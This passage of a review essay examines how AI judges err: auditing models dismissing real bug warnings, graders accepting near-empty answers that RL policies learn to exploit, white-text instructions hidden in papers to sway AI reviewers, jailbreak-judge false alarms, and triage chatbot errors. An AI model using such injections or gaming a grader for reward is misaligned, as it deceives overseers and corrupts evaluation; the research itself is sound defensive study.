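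Scrutiny can also lead a model to dismiss a correct alarm. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, note that one harmful execution is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a warning requires ruling out every harmful execution. They tested methods for filtering 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which pointed to confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed 11 to 18 of those 40.

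In one of the bugs, some large negative numbers pass a check that rejects values above 16, then become positive when the program converts them to a shorter format. The check comes just before the code uses the values, so the warning about this bug looks false.

Liu and Gao advise developers to treat a tool's guarantees as the riskiest input, because models already check its alarms. Li and colleagues' results show that following this advice would leave a large risk, since a model that readily disputes alarms may also dispute correct ones. Dismissing a correct alarm causes a false clearance, just as accepting a false guarantee does.

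The asymmetry may also be weaker outside code. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a pilot in which four Claude models were given false results from an image-analysis tool after answering correctly. When the tool reported a false finding, the models abandoned 83%, 43%, 20% and 8% of their correct answers. When it denied a real finding, they abandoned 88%, 50%, 17% and 17%. With only 20 cases, these differences are too small to show that either kind of error misleads the models more.

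### Rewording the notes and checking them separately

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Rewording each assurance as a claim "to verify" gave the best early result, but this result was not repeated on new functions. They then developed further methods on a separate set and chose one for a final test on 300 unseen pairs. In the chosen method, a separate call to the model checks each claim against the code. The auditing model then receives the remaining claims and a list of those the code contradicts.

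| Method and test | Model | Detection under false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, main set | deepseek-chat | 64% → 82% |
| Rewording, new functions | deepseek-chat | 38% → 45%, not significant |
| Separate check, development set | deepseek-chat | 59% → 72% |
| Separate check, final test | deepseek-chat | 54% → 66% |
| Separate check, final test | qwen-plus | 78% → 84%, not significant |

The failed replication is a reason to be cautious about prompt fixes in general. Liu and Gao picked the rewording from four candidates and first measured its benefit on the same 83 functions, which favours a candidate that happened to do well on those functions.

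The separate check improved deepseek-chat's detection by 12 points (95% interval 5 to 19) and left its accuracy with true notes unchanged. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large, and detection with true notes fell by 5 points. Both changes could be due to chance. The final test did not include false alarms.

Telling the model which claims were false seems to matter. On the development set, listing them raised detection by 13 points, compared with 6 for silently removing them. The method requires two calls per audit instead of one.

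Fox and colleagues found a similar remedy for missed omissions in clinical notes. Listing the facts in the consultation and checking the note for each one restored some of the judge's ability to detect omissions, while other changes to its instructions did little. One version of this method caught 25% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

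Li and colleagues had an analysis tool, rather than the language model, make the final decision on each warning. The model writes a small program that recreates the conditions around the warning, and the tool checks whether the error can occur there. If the tool cannot rule the error out, the warning stays. With GPT-5.5, this method removed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept the warnings for all 40 real bugs. It was 2.0 to 5.5 points less accurate overall than letting GPT-5.5 decide, because it kept more false alarms.

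### Human automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag (omission errors) and to act on its incorrect advice (commission errors).

A reassuring result can lead a person to stop searching, much as an assurance seems to lead a model to stop. *MDEF-AI* proposes the term "AI omission trust" for clinicians' tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe.

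But people also follow false alarms. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave radiologists chest X-rays with made-up AI results and analysed the decisions of five of them. When the supposed AI called a cancer case "normal", the radiologists missed the cancer 21–33% of the time, compared with 2.7% without AI. When it called a healthy case "abnormal", they ordered needless follow-up 81–86% of the time, compared with 51% without AI. The false reassurances shifted their decisions by about 1.1 to 1.5 standard deviations and the false alarms by 0.8 to 1.0, but this difference is not reliable because the study had only four false reassurances and eight false alarms.

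The radiologists moved towards the AI's claim whether it reported an abnormality or reported none, whereas Liu and Gao's models often moved away from false alarms. This may be because a function that has been fixed contains a check that the model can find and quote, while a healthy X-ray contains no comparable proof that there is no tumour.

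## Automated graders and AI peer reviewers

A grader that has the correct answer should have an easier job than a code auditor looking for a missing check, because it only has to compare two answers. Language models now do much of this grading. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI judge as a language model that receives one or more pieces of work, along with instructions and criteria, and returns a score, a ranking, a choice or a written assessment. Researchers who study graders usually call a false clearance a false positive.

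### Near-empty answers marked correct

Developers can also use a grader's verdicts to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy writes answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup for questions with known answers. The grader reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, then replies "YES", which gives a reward of 1, or "NO", which gives 0.

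Zhao and colleagues found a flaw in this arrangement when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. These are some of the false-positive rates:

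| Judge | Average | Highest for one answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained as a grader) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained to resist) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

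The rates behind these averages differ widely by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on general factual questions, but it did so on 57.7% of MATH, a set of school competition problems.

These judges are not lenient with ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-72B agrees closely with human graders (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and is 94% accurate on VerifyBench, a standard test of graders. It fails on answers that a person would not normally submit. Removing the question from its prompt cut its false-positive rate from 88% to 0% on simple arithmetic problems, but only from 62% to 50% on open-ended questions. This may be because a judge with no answer to check compares the reference answer with the question instead and finds that they match.

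Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was not a reliable fix. It lowered the average rate from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers from an existing dataset and 20,000 new examples, each a solution's first sentence labeled "NO". Most of the improvement came from the existing data. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same model on only those 160,000 answers, already had a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The new examples mattered more in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

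Training on extra "NO" examples could have made the judge too likely to reject. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, and its VerifyBench accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 95.0%. Neither measure separates wrong rejections from wrong acceptances, so a slight bias towards rejection could go unnoticed.

### A wider search

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, replaced the ten hand-picked answers with an automatic search for short, ordinary-looking strings that a judge would accept. They tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets. When a string replaced the whole answer, the false-positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of the 24 judge–dataset pairs. The ten hand-picked answers, scored the same way, averaged 54–72% on three of the datasets and 97% on the fourth.

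These rates are high partly because an attack counts as a success on a question if any string in the pool works, and one pool held 936 strings. The median rate for a single string was 30%. The strings worked less well when the researchers added them to a wrong solution instead of submitting the strings alone. The average rate was then 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised maths grader, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

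The prompt around the answer may matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge accepted the answer "Thought process:" on 54% of general questions. In Li, Wu and Liu's test on the same dataset, the ten answers combined fooled it on only 0.3% of the questions they counted.

### Why training finds false clearances

Suppose a policy gets a share a of questions right, and the judge accepts a share r of right answers and w of ordinary wrong ones. A genuine attempt then earns this average reward:

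a × r + (1 − a) × w

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects. Once a policy has tried both empty answers and genuine attempts, training favours empty answers if their average reward is higher. As an invented example, suppose the judge accepts 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A weak policy that gets 15% of questions right averages 0.19 per genuine attempt, so it gains from any empty phrase that the judge accepts more than 19% of the time. A policy that gets 80% right averages 0.79 and has much less to gain.

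When the judge wrongly rejects a right answer, that answer gets no reward, so the policy tends to write fewer answers like it. Wrongly accepted answers get the full reward and become more common. The judge's errors therefore become mostly false clearances even if the judge never changes, because training changes the answers it grades.

Li, Wu and Liu observed this in practice when they trained a small policy on maths problems ten times, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did not show the policy any of the strings they had found. Five of the ten runs collapsed, which they defined as producing at least 200 false positives among 8,000 answers. Across these runs and ten more on another dataset, 88% of the false positives were empty answers. A larger policy solved more problems and exploited the judge less, as the formula predicts, but three runs still produced between 96 and 191 false positives.

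They then retrained the judge on the strings, labelled "No", together with correct answers in untidy formats, labelled "Yes". None of ten new runs collapsed. The average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. The retrained judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers in a separate test, but those answers had the same untidy formats as its training examples, so it might reject more correct answers in other formats.

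A low false-positive rate on a fixed list of strings does not guarantee safe training. The judge general-verifier accepted such strings on fewer than 4% of questions, yet all five training runs that used it collapsed. When it scored an unfinished solution, it made up the missing answer and approved it.

### Hidden instructions in papers

Peer review has no reference answer, and a paper's author writes nearly everything the reviewer reads. An author who expects a reviewer to paste the paper into a chatbot can hide an instruction in it, for example in white text on a white page. Researchers found such instructions in 18 preprints in 2025. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, now treats hidden instructions as research misconduct.

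Estimates of how well hidden instructions work differ widely. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,441 papers and found that the average rating rose only from 6.86 to 7.21 on a ten-point scale. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reported a rise from 5.34 to 7.99. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 papers and found that several accepted every paper.

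Part of the difference comes from what the researchers inserted and how they measured its effect. Ye, Pang and colleagues inserted a detailed passage stressing the paper's strengths and playing down its weaknesses. About 92% of the passage's points reappeared in the AI's review. A second model then estimated a rating from the text of each review, so a review that copied the passage would naturally score well.

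Zhu and colleagues hid a general request for a positive review in the papers. They told the reviewing model to be critical and gave it a reference paper for each possible score. When the hidden text was instead an instruction to give a score of 10, GPT-5-mini gave that score to 30% of papers and the older GPT-4o-mini to 57%. GPT-5-mini never gave a 10 without this instruction.

Keuper also tested GPT-5-mini, and its acceptance rate rose from 54% to 100%, so the choice of model can't explain the gap between these two studies. Keuper inserted an explicit request for high scores immediately before the paper and included no reference papers in the reviewing prompt. The measures also differed. Keuper counted ratings of 6 or more as acceptances, so a rise of only one point, from 5 to 6, turns a rejection into an acceptance.

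Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, provide the clearest comparison of models and wordings, because they used the same 100 papers throughout. These are the average ratings:

| Reviewer | No instruction | Asks for a positive review | Asks for acceptance | Asks for both | Outlines the whole review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 7.07 | 8.94 | 7.71 |
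| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 7.73 | 7.99 | 9.86 | 8.45 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.55 | 5.93 | 6.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.38 | 7.58 | 7.17 | 7.84 | 7.19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 8.45 | 6.96 | 9.61 | 9.05 |

The effect ranges from a 0.1-point fall to a 3.5-point rise. Asking for both worked best on four of the models but barely affected GPT-5, which was most influenced by the detailed outline. A test with one model and one wording could therefore show almost any effect in this range.

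### Lenient reviewers and the ceiling

Many AI reviewers are lenient even without hidden instructions, so an attack has less room to raise their ratings. In Zhu and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini gave an average rating of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. It gave at least 5 points to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, and the researchers conclude that it would have found 95.8% of them acceptable. But 5 means "borderline reject" on the conference's scale. The overall distribution of ratings implies that at least about 60% of the rejected papers got 6 or more, which is still a high rate of false clearance.

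This leniency depends partly on how high the model sets its bar for a good rating, which the prompt can change. Telling GPT-5-mini to act as the harshest member of a review committee cut the share of papers rated 8 from 50% to 7%. Leniency also depends on the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower.

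An attack meant to raise a paper's rating can look harmless if the rating is already high. *Publish to Perish* (2025) copied a hidden instruction from a real preprint into two papers with average ratings of 8.3 and 8, which then received 8.7 and 8. To leave more room for an increase, Li, Xiong and colleagues measured the effect only on papers that a model had first rated below 8. Hidden instructions raised a substantial share of these to 8 or more, though the share varied widely between model families.

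Keuper also inserted text that called the paper bad and asked for low scores. These are the acceptance rates for five of the ten models:

| Reviewer | No instruction | Told the paper is good | Told the paper is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

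Keuper's abstract states that many models accept more than 95% of unmanipulated papers, but only two of the ten models did, and two more accepted 94%. Human reviewers gave acceptable scores 43% of the time.

The praise and criticism instructions both moved Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate as far as it could go, up 6 points and down 94, so the difference doesn't show that the model is more sensitive to criticism. GPT-5-mini started near the middle, and the two effects were almost equal. Ministral 8B is a better candidate for a real asymmetry. Praise raised its acceptance rate by 1 of a possible 11 points, and criticism lowered it by 47 of a possible 89. These changes correspond to criterion shifts of about 0.05 and 1.4 standard deviations.

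Llama-3.1-70B and two other models hardly reacted to either instruction. All three gave many ratings that aren't on the conference's scale, so they may simply be bad at following instructions.

So the models that could be manipulated would reject papers on command as readily as they accept them. In practice, hidden instructions cause false clearances because authors write them to get their own papers accepted.

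The simplest defence is to have the software read images of the pages, where white text is invisible. Keuper found that tools working from images left out the hidden text, while those that extracted text from the file included it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gave a reviewing system both the images and the extracted text, which helped it detect text that was missing from the images. Its average score changed less than the other systems' did, but the changes varied so much between papers (standard deviation up to 2.46 points) that some scores must still have shifted a lot. Zhou and colleagues asked the reviewing model to look for hidden instructions. This greatly weakened the attacks, but attackers could partly get around it by wording their instructions to avoid detection.

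### Longer work records and more rejections

Text that argues for acceptance can also have the opposite effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI overseers check restaurant recommendations made by an AI assistant. Each of the 19 tasks listed several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and included excerpts from customer reviews. The assistant recommended either a restaurant that met every requirement or one that failed exactly one, and the evidence of the failure was always visible.

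The researchers varied the record of the assistant's work and whether each excerpt was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. The overseers saw no record, a short summary, a detailed walk through each requirement, or the detailed version with an added claim to have double-checked one requirement. A rejection counts as a flag here, so a more negative criterion (c) means that the overseers rejected more readily. These are the pooled results for excerpts without labels:

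| Work record | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with double-check | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The longer records made the overseers reject more correct work but did not make them miss more errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers' criterion for rejecting work shifted, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell flawed work from correct work, stayed intact. The increase in false alarms is clear, but the evidence on sensitivity is thin because the overseers caught almost every error. They missed 1.4% of the flawed recommendations without a record, or about four of 285, and none with a detailed record. If they had missed four again, d', the measure of sensitivity, would have fallen to about 1.9.

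In the unlabelled condition, rejection was sometimes reasonable. An overseer could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described, and about 60% of the explanations for wrong rejections mentioned this. Labelling each excerpt with the restaurant's name eliminated that complaint and lowered the false-alarm rates:

| Overseer | Correct work rejected, no labels (no record → longest record) | Correct work rejected, with labels (no record → longest record) |
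|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

With the longest record, labels moved c from −2.05 to −1.38 for Qwen and from −1.29 to −0.93 for Gemma. False alarms still rose with record length, so the missing labels were only part of the cause. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as failed because no excerpt confirmed it. The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were much less affected. Their false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels, and did not reliably increase with them.

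Work records and hidden instructions have opposite effects, perhaps because a hidden instruction tells a reviewer what to conclude, while a detailed record gives an overseer more claims to check. These overseers had also been told to verify the assistant's claims and knew that it was sometimes wrong. Claude Code similarly became more suspicious when a comment in the code claimed security credentials. A confident record might still cause false clearances when errors are hidden or there is less evidence.

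Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the work is flawed, a detailed record is worth including only when a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### Safety judges on unfamiliar replies

Researchers also use AI judges to count how often an attack makes a chatbot give a harmful reply. A false positive here is a false alarm, meaning that the judge labels a harmless reply "harmful". Such judges often agree well with people on standard tests, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that those tests leave out three kinds of distribution shift. Attacks can distort a chatbot's writing, chatbots differ in how they write, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others.

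The study attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests, using several methods. One judge, StrongREJECT, screened the replies, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They considered 5,205 of these harmless, so 78% of the flags were false alarms. (The paper gives 78% as the harmful share, but its counts show the reverse.)

This differs from the judge's false-alarm rate on ordinary replies because some attacks make thousands of attempts at each request. Even a judge that seldom errs will eventually flag a harmless reply as harmful, and the attack then counts as a success. The search selects for the judge's false alarms, just as training selects for a grader's false clearances. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

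Four other judges then assessed a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies from the same collection. Their average accuracy was only slightly above 50%. JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on one model, which corresponds to a d' between about −0.1 and 0.5. These low values reflect a loss of sensitivity, so changing the cut-off would not help much. The test was unusually hard because StrongREJECT had already filtered out the replies it rated safe, including most of the obvious refusals. The judges would probably do better on a full set of replies.

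The study provides little evidence about false clearances, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had passed as safe. Its correction multiplies the reported success rate by the share of flags that were right, which removes false alarms but doesn't add back harmful replies that the judge missed, so corrected rates can only go down. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which text optimised to fool a safety judge made it pass up to 100% of harmful replies as safe.

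## Medical triage chatbots

A medical triage chatbot tells people how urgently they need care. Doctors call it under-triage when the chatbot recommends less urgent care than a patient needs (a false clearance) and over-triage when it recommends more (a false alarm). *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

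Under-triage can delay treatment that would have saved a life. Over-triage usually causes the patient some worry and a wasted trip, but it can also harm other people, because crowded emergency departments tend to treat patients later. Triage has more than two possible answers, so the same chatbot can under-triage its sickest users and over-triage its healthiest ones.

### The ChatGPT Health test

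OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test completed within days of the launch. The test used 60 vignettes, or short descriptions of a patient. These covered 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms and history only and once with objective findings such as laboratory results. Each vignette had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends made a remark, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses, each of which had to end in one of four letters.

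For half of the vignettes, three doctors had agreed on a single correct level. These are the results for that half:

| Correct level | Responses | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | – | 35% | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 1% | 77% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 64 | 52% | 48% | – |

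The tool under-triaged the case in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, always recommending a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged the case in 83 of its 128 responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by one level and never to the emergency department.

The emergency figure rests on only two scenarios. Of the 33 errors, 28 came from 32 responses about an asthma attack, and five came from 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the asthma case, the tool often named a warning sign but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no errors in 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. One of the paper's reviewers concluded that the tool handles emergencies better than the headline suggests. The reviewer also noted that the count of 960 responses overstates the size of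 the test, since most of the variations hardly affected the answers.

### A pull towards the middle

A four-level scale has three cut-offs, and each can be too high or too low. The published counts give these approximate values for the lowest and highest, with a recommendation of the more urgent option counted as a flag:

| Decision | Flagged when needed | Flagged when not needed | c |
|---|---|---|---|
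| See a doctor, not stay at home | 97% | 65% | −1.2 |
| Go to the emergency department, not wait | 48% | 8–9% | +0.7 |

ChatGPT Health was too ready to send people to a doctor and too reluctant to send them to an emergency department. These errors run in opposite directions, so a single instruction to be more or less cautious could not correct both. More caution overall would catch more emergencies but send even more people with sore throats to a doctor.

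Some pull towards the middle is unavoidable, because errors at either end of a scale can only go inwards. But this doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the middle levels can err in both directions. If accuracy were equal at every level, the middle levels should have had more errors, and they had far fewer. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases are rare in the training data, but they did not test this. The pattern is also inconsistent, since 35 of the 37 errors at level C went up to the emergency department, away from the middle.

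Test results shifted the tool's recommendations more consistently, usually toward less urgent care. The study's supplementary tables show that over-triage of non-urgent cases fell from 95% to 34% when the vignette included objective findings. This shift can also be harmful. The tool sent all 16 ketoacidosis patients to the emergency department when given only their symptoms, but only 11 of 16 when also given the blood results that confirmed the condition. In some explanations, it described the normal potassium reading as reassuring. In asthma cases, however, under-triage fell slightly when test results were included, from 15 of 16 responses to 13.

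### Reassurance from family and friends

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether a friend's opinion, a social cue like those that sway chat assistants, changed recommendations on the 30 borderline vignettes, where two neighbouring triage levels were both acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a friend's opinion and 32 of 240 with one. The reported odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between vignettes, while the raw counts give about 4.5. Either way, the opinions clearly made borderline answers less stable.

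The paper's abstract describes the remarks as family or friends minimising symptoms and reports that most shifts went towards less urgent care. That was a bare majority, 21 of 40. Eight of the 40 shifts happened without a remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 shifts with a remark went towards less urgent care. According to the methods section, some remarks were false alarms and others false reassurance. A tool that followed both kinds equally would produce a near-even split, and so would one that became erratic whenever a remark was present.

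The paper doesn't give separate counts for reassuring and alarming remarks, so it can't show a lean towards false clearance. The clear-cut cases don't suggest one. Among patients in those cases who needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (15 of 112 responses) than without (20 of 112), a difference that could be chance. The harm in borderline cases was small, since 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still acceptable.

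### Letters and free text

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argued in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that many of the errors arose because the models had to answer with a single letter, which real users don't ask for. They used their own asthma emergency case to test five newer models, each 25 times with a single-letter answer and 25 times with free text. When restricted to a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 16% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time in free text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

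The researchers later tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, and the effect reversed. These are the under-triage rates for the four emergency vignettes:

| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's language | 21% | 50% |

The latest version of the paper therefore withdraws the general claim that natural conversation fixes triage. Its 17% is also not directly comparable with the original 52%, because it covers only one variant of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of those same four prompts.

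Scoring explains part of the reversal. Two AI judges converted each free-text answer into a letter, and every answer to an emergency case that they scored as not urgent enough received a C. Many of these answers were conditional plans. For the ketoacidosis case without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges scored the main recommendation, a same-day visit, and ignored the conditions. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have.

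However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the models wrote new answers for each format, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring. The test also ended after one message, whereas a real patient could have replied with a glucose reading.

The correct answer is in dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The doctor who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. If a visit within 24–48 hours was acceptable, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 dangerous errors would no longer count as dangerous errors.

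### Where the format effect appears inside open models

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked inside three small open models as they judged the rewritten vignettes. Free text was 17 points more accurate than letters in Gemma 3 4B, but 10 points less accurate in Gemma 3 12B and 7 points less in Qwen3-8B, where the gap could be chance. The direction of the errors varied too:

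| Model | Letters: too low / too high | Free text: too low / too high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 / 7 | 5 / 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4 / 7 | 8 / 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 / 3 | 8 / 6 |

Requiring a letter made two of the models lean towards under-triage, while free-text errors were fairly balanced in all three.

The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect emergencies from the models' internal activity. While a model was reading the case, the classifiers separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.95–1.00. Just before the model answered, the AUC was about 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.8 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.5 in Qwen3-8B, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the format effect appears when the model selects an answer rather than when it reads the case.

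The classifier results alone are weak support for this. These models process text from left to right, and the instruction to choose a letter came after the case, so it could hardly have changed how they read the case. The signal also faded about as much before free-text answers as before letter answers, so the fading can't explain why the two kinds of answer differ.

Other results point more directly to answer selection. Just before the models gave a letter answer, their internal activity mainly reflected the list of options. In the two Gemma models, the most active internal patterns at that point were almost entirely different from those before a free-text answer. Shuffling which letter stood for which urgency level raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 55% to 70%, close to its 72% in free text. In the 14 cases that it got right only in free text, it had chosen the letter for a visit within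 weeks when the patient needed one within 48 hours. The cause is still unknown, because altering the internal patterns linked to the format changed at most two of the 60 answers.

### Irrelevant details scored by direction

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured which way irrelevant details push a recommendation. They had open models rate children's emergency visits on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a hospital scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). They then added one detail, such as the patient's race or housing, and subtracted the old rating from the new one. A positive difference means the model rated the visit less urgent, which is an undertriage shift, and a negative difference is an overtriage shift. The researchers had instructed the models in the prompt to ignore such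 details.

| Model | Race or language: less urgent | Race or language: more urgent | Living conditions: less urgent | Living conditions: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 31% | 9% | 37% | 4% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 27% | 44% | 48% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21% | 32% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 1% | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for triage | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

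Whether ratings rise or fall depends on the model and, for MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, also on the kind of detail. An average would hide much of this variation. Across all the details tested, including some that could matter medically, GPT-OSS-120B changed 41% of its ratings, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, leaving a mean shift of −0.01 levels.

The comparison lacks a neutral baseline, because the original prompt contained no extra detail. Adding a note that the patient spoke English made the standard Qwen2.5-7B lower the urgency in 14% of cases and raise it in 5%. With a note that the patient needed an interpreter, it lowered the urgency in 9% and raised it in 17%. Needing an interpreter therefore pushed the model towards urgency relative to speaking English. Housing had a similar effect. A note about stable housing lowered the urgency in 18% of cases and raised it in 1%,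 while one about homelessness or unstable housing raised it in 16%.

The fine-tuned model raised the urgency every time the added detail was a seizure in progress, so its stability does not mean that it ignored everything added to a case.

### Comparisons with doctors

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models, including GPT-4o, with ten doctors. For each case, the model or doctor decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. Rewriting the case in a more emotional or anxious tone, or changing or removing the patient's gender, often increased this tendency. But some rewrites made Qwen2.5-32B much more likely to withhold needed care, and DeepSeek-R1-32B often erred in both directions.

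The scoring favours the doctors because their own votes helped decide the correct answer, which was the majority vote of three doctors on the original case. With two options and three voters, at least two-thirds of the votes must match the majority. The models' instability is better established, because it also appeared in cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same after the rewriting. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the doctors' rose by 0.8.

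Doctors also make better use of information that arrives gradually. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models increasingly long portions of conversations between nurses and patients. The models based their ratings mainly on the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint. Removing those turns changed the models' agreement with the correct ratings at every later stage, but removing later turns made almost no difference. In four open models, the probability of the correct rating fell by a factor of roughly two to six as the conversation went on.

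The researchers also let models and three emergency clinicians choose when to commit to a rating. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct ratings, the clinicians scored 0.89–0.94 and the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians usually waited for more of the conversation than the models did.

This anchoring on the first complaint led to errors in both directions. The models' ratings clustered at ESI levels 2 and 3 whatever the patient's condition, so they under-triaged the most urgent patients and over-triaged the least urgent. ChatGPT Health's answers followed a similar pattern, but these models' ratings clustered slightly to the urgent side of the middle.

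### Error rates of newer models

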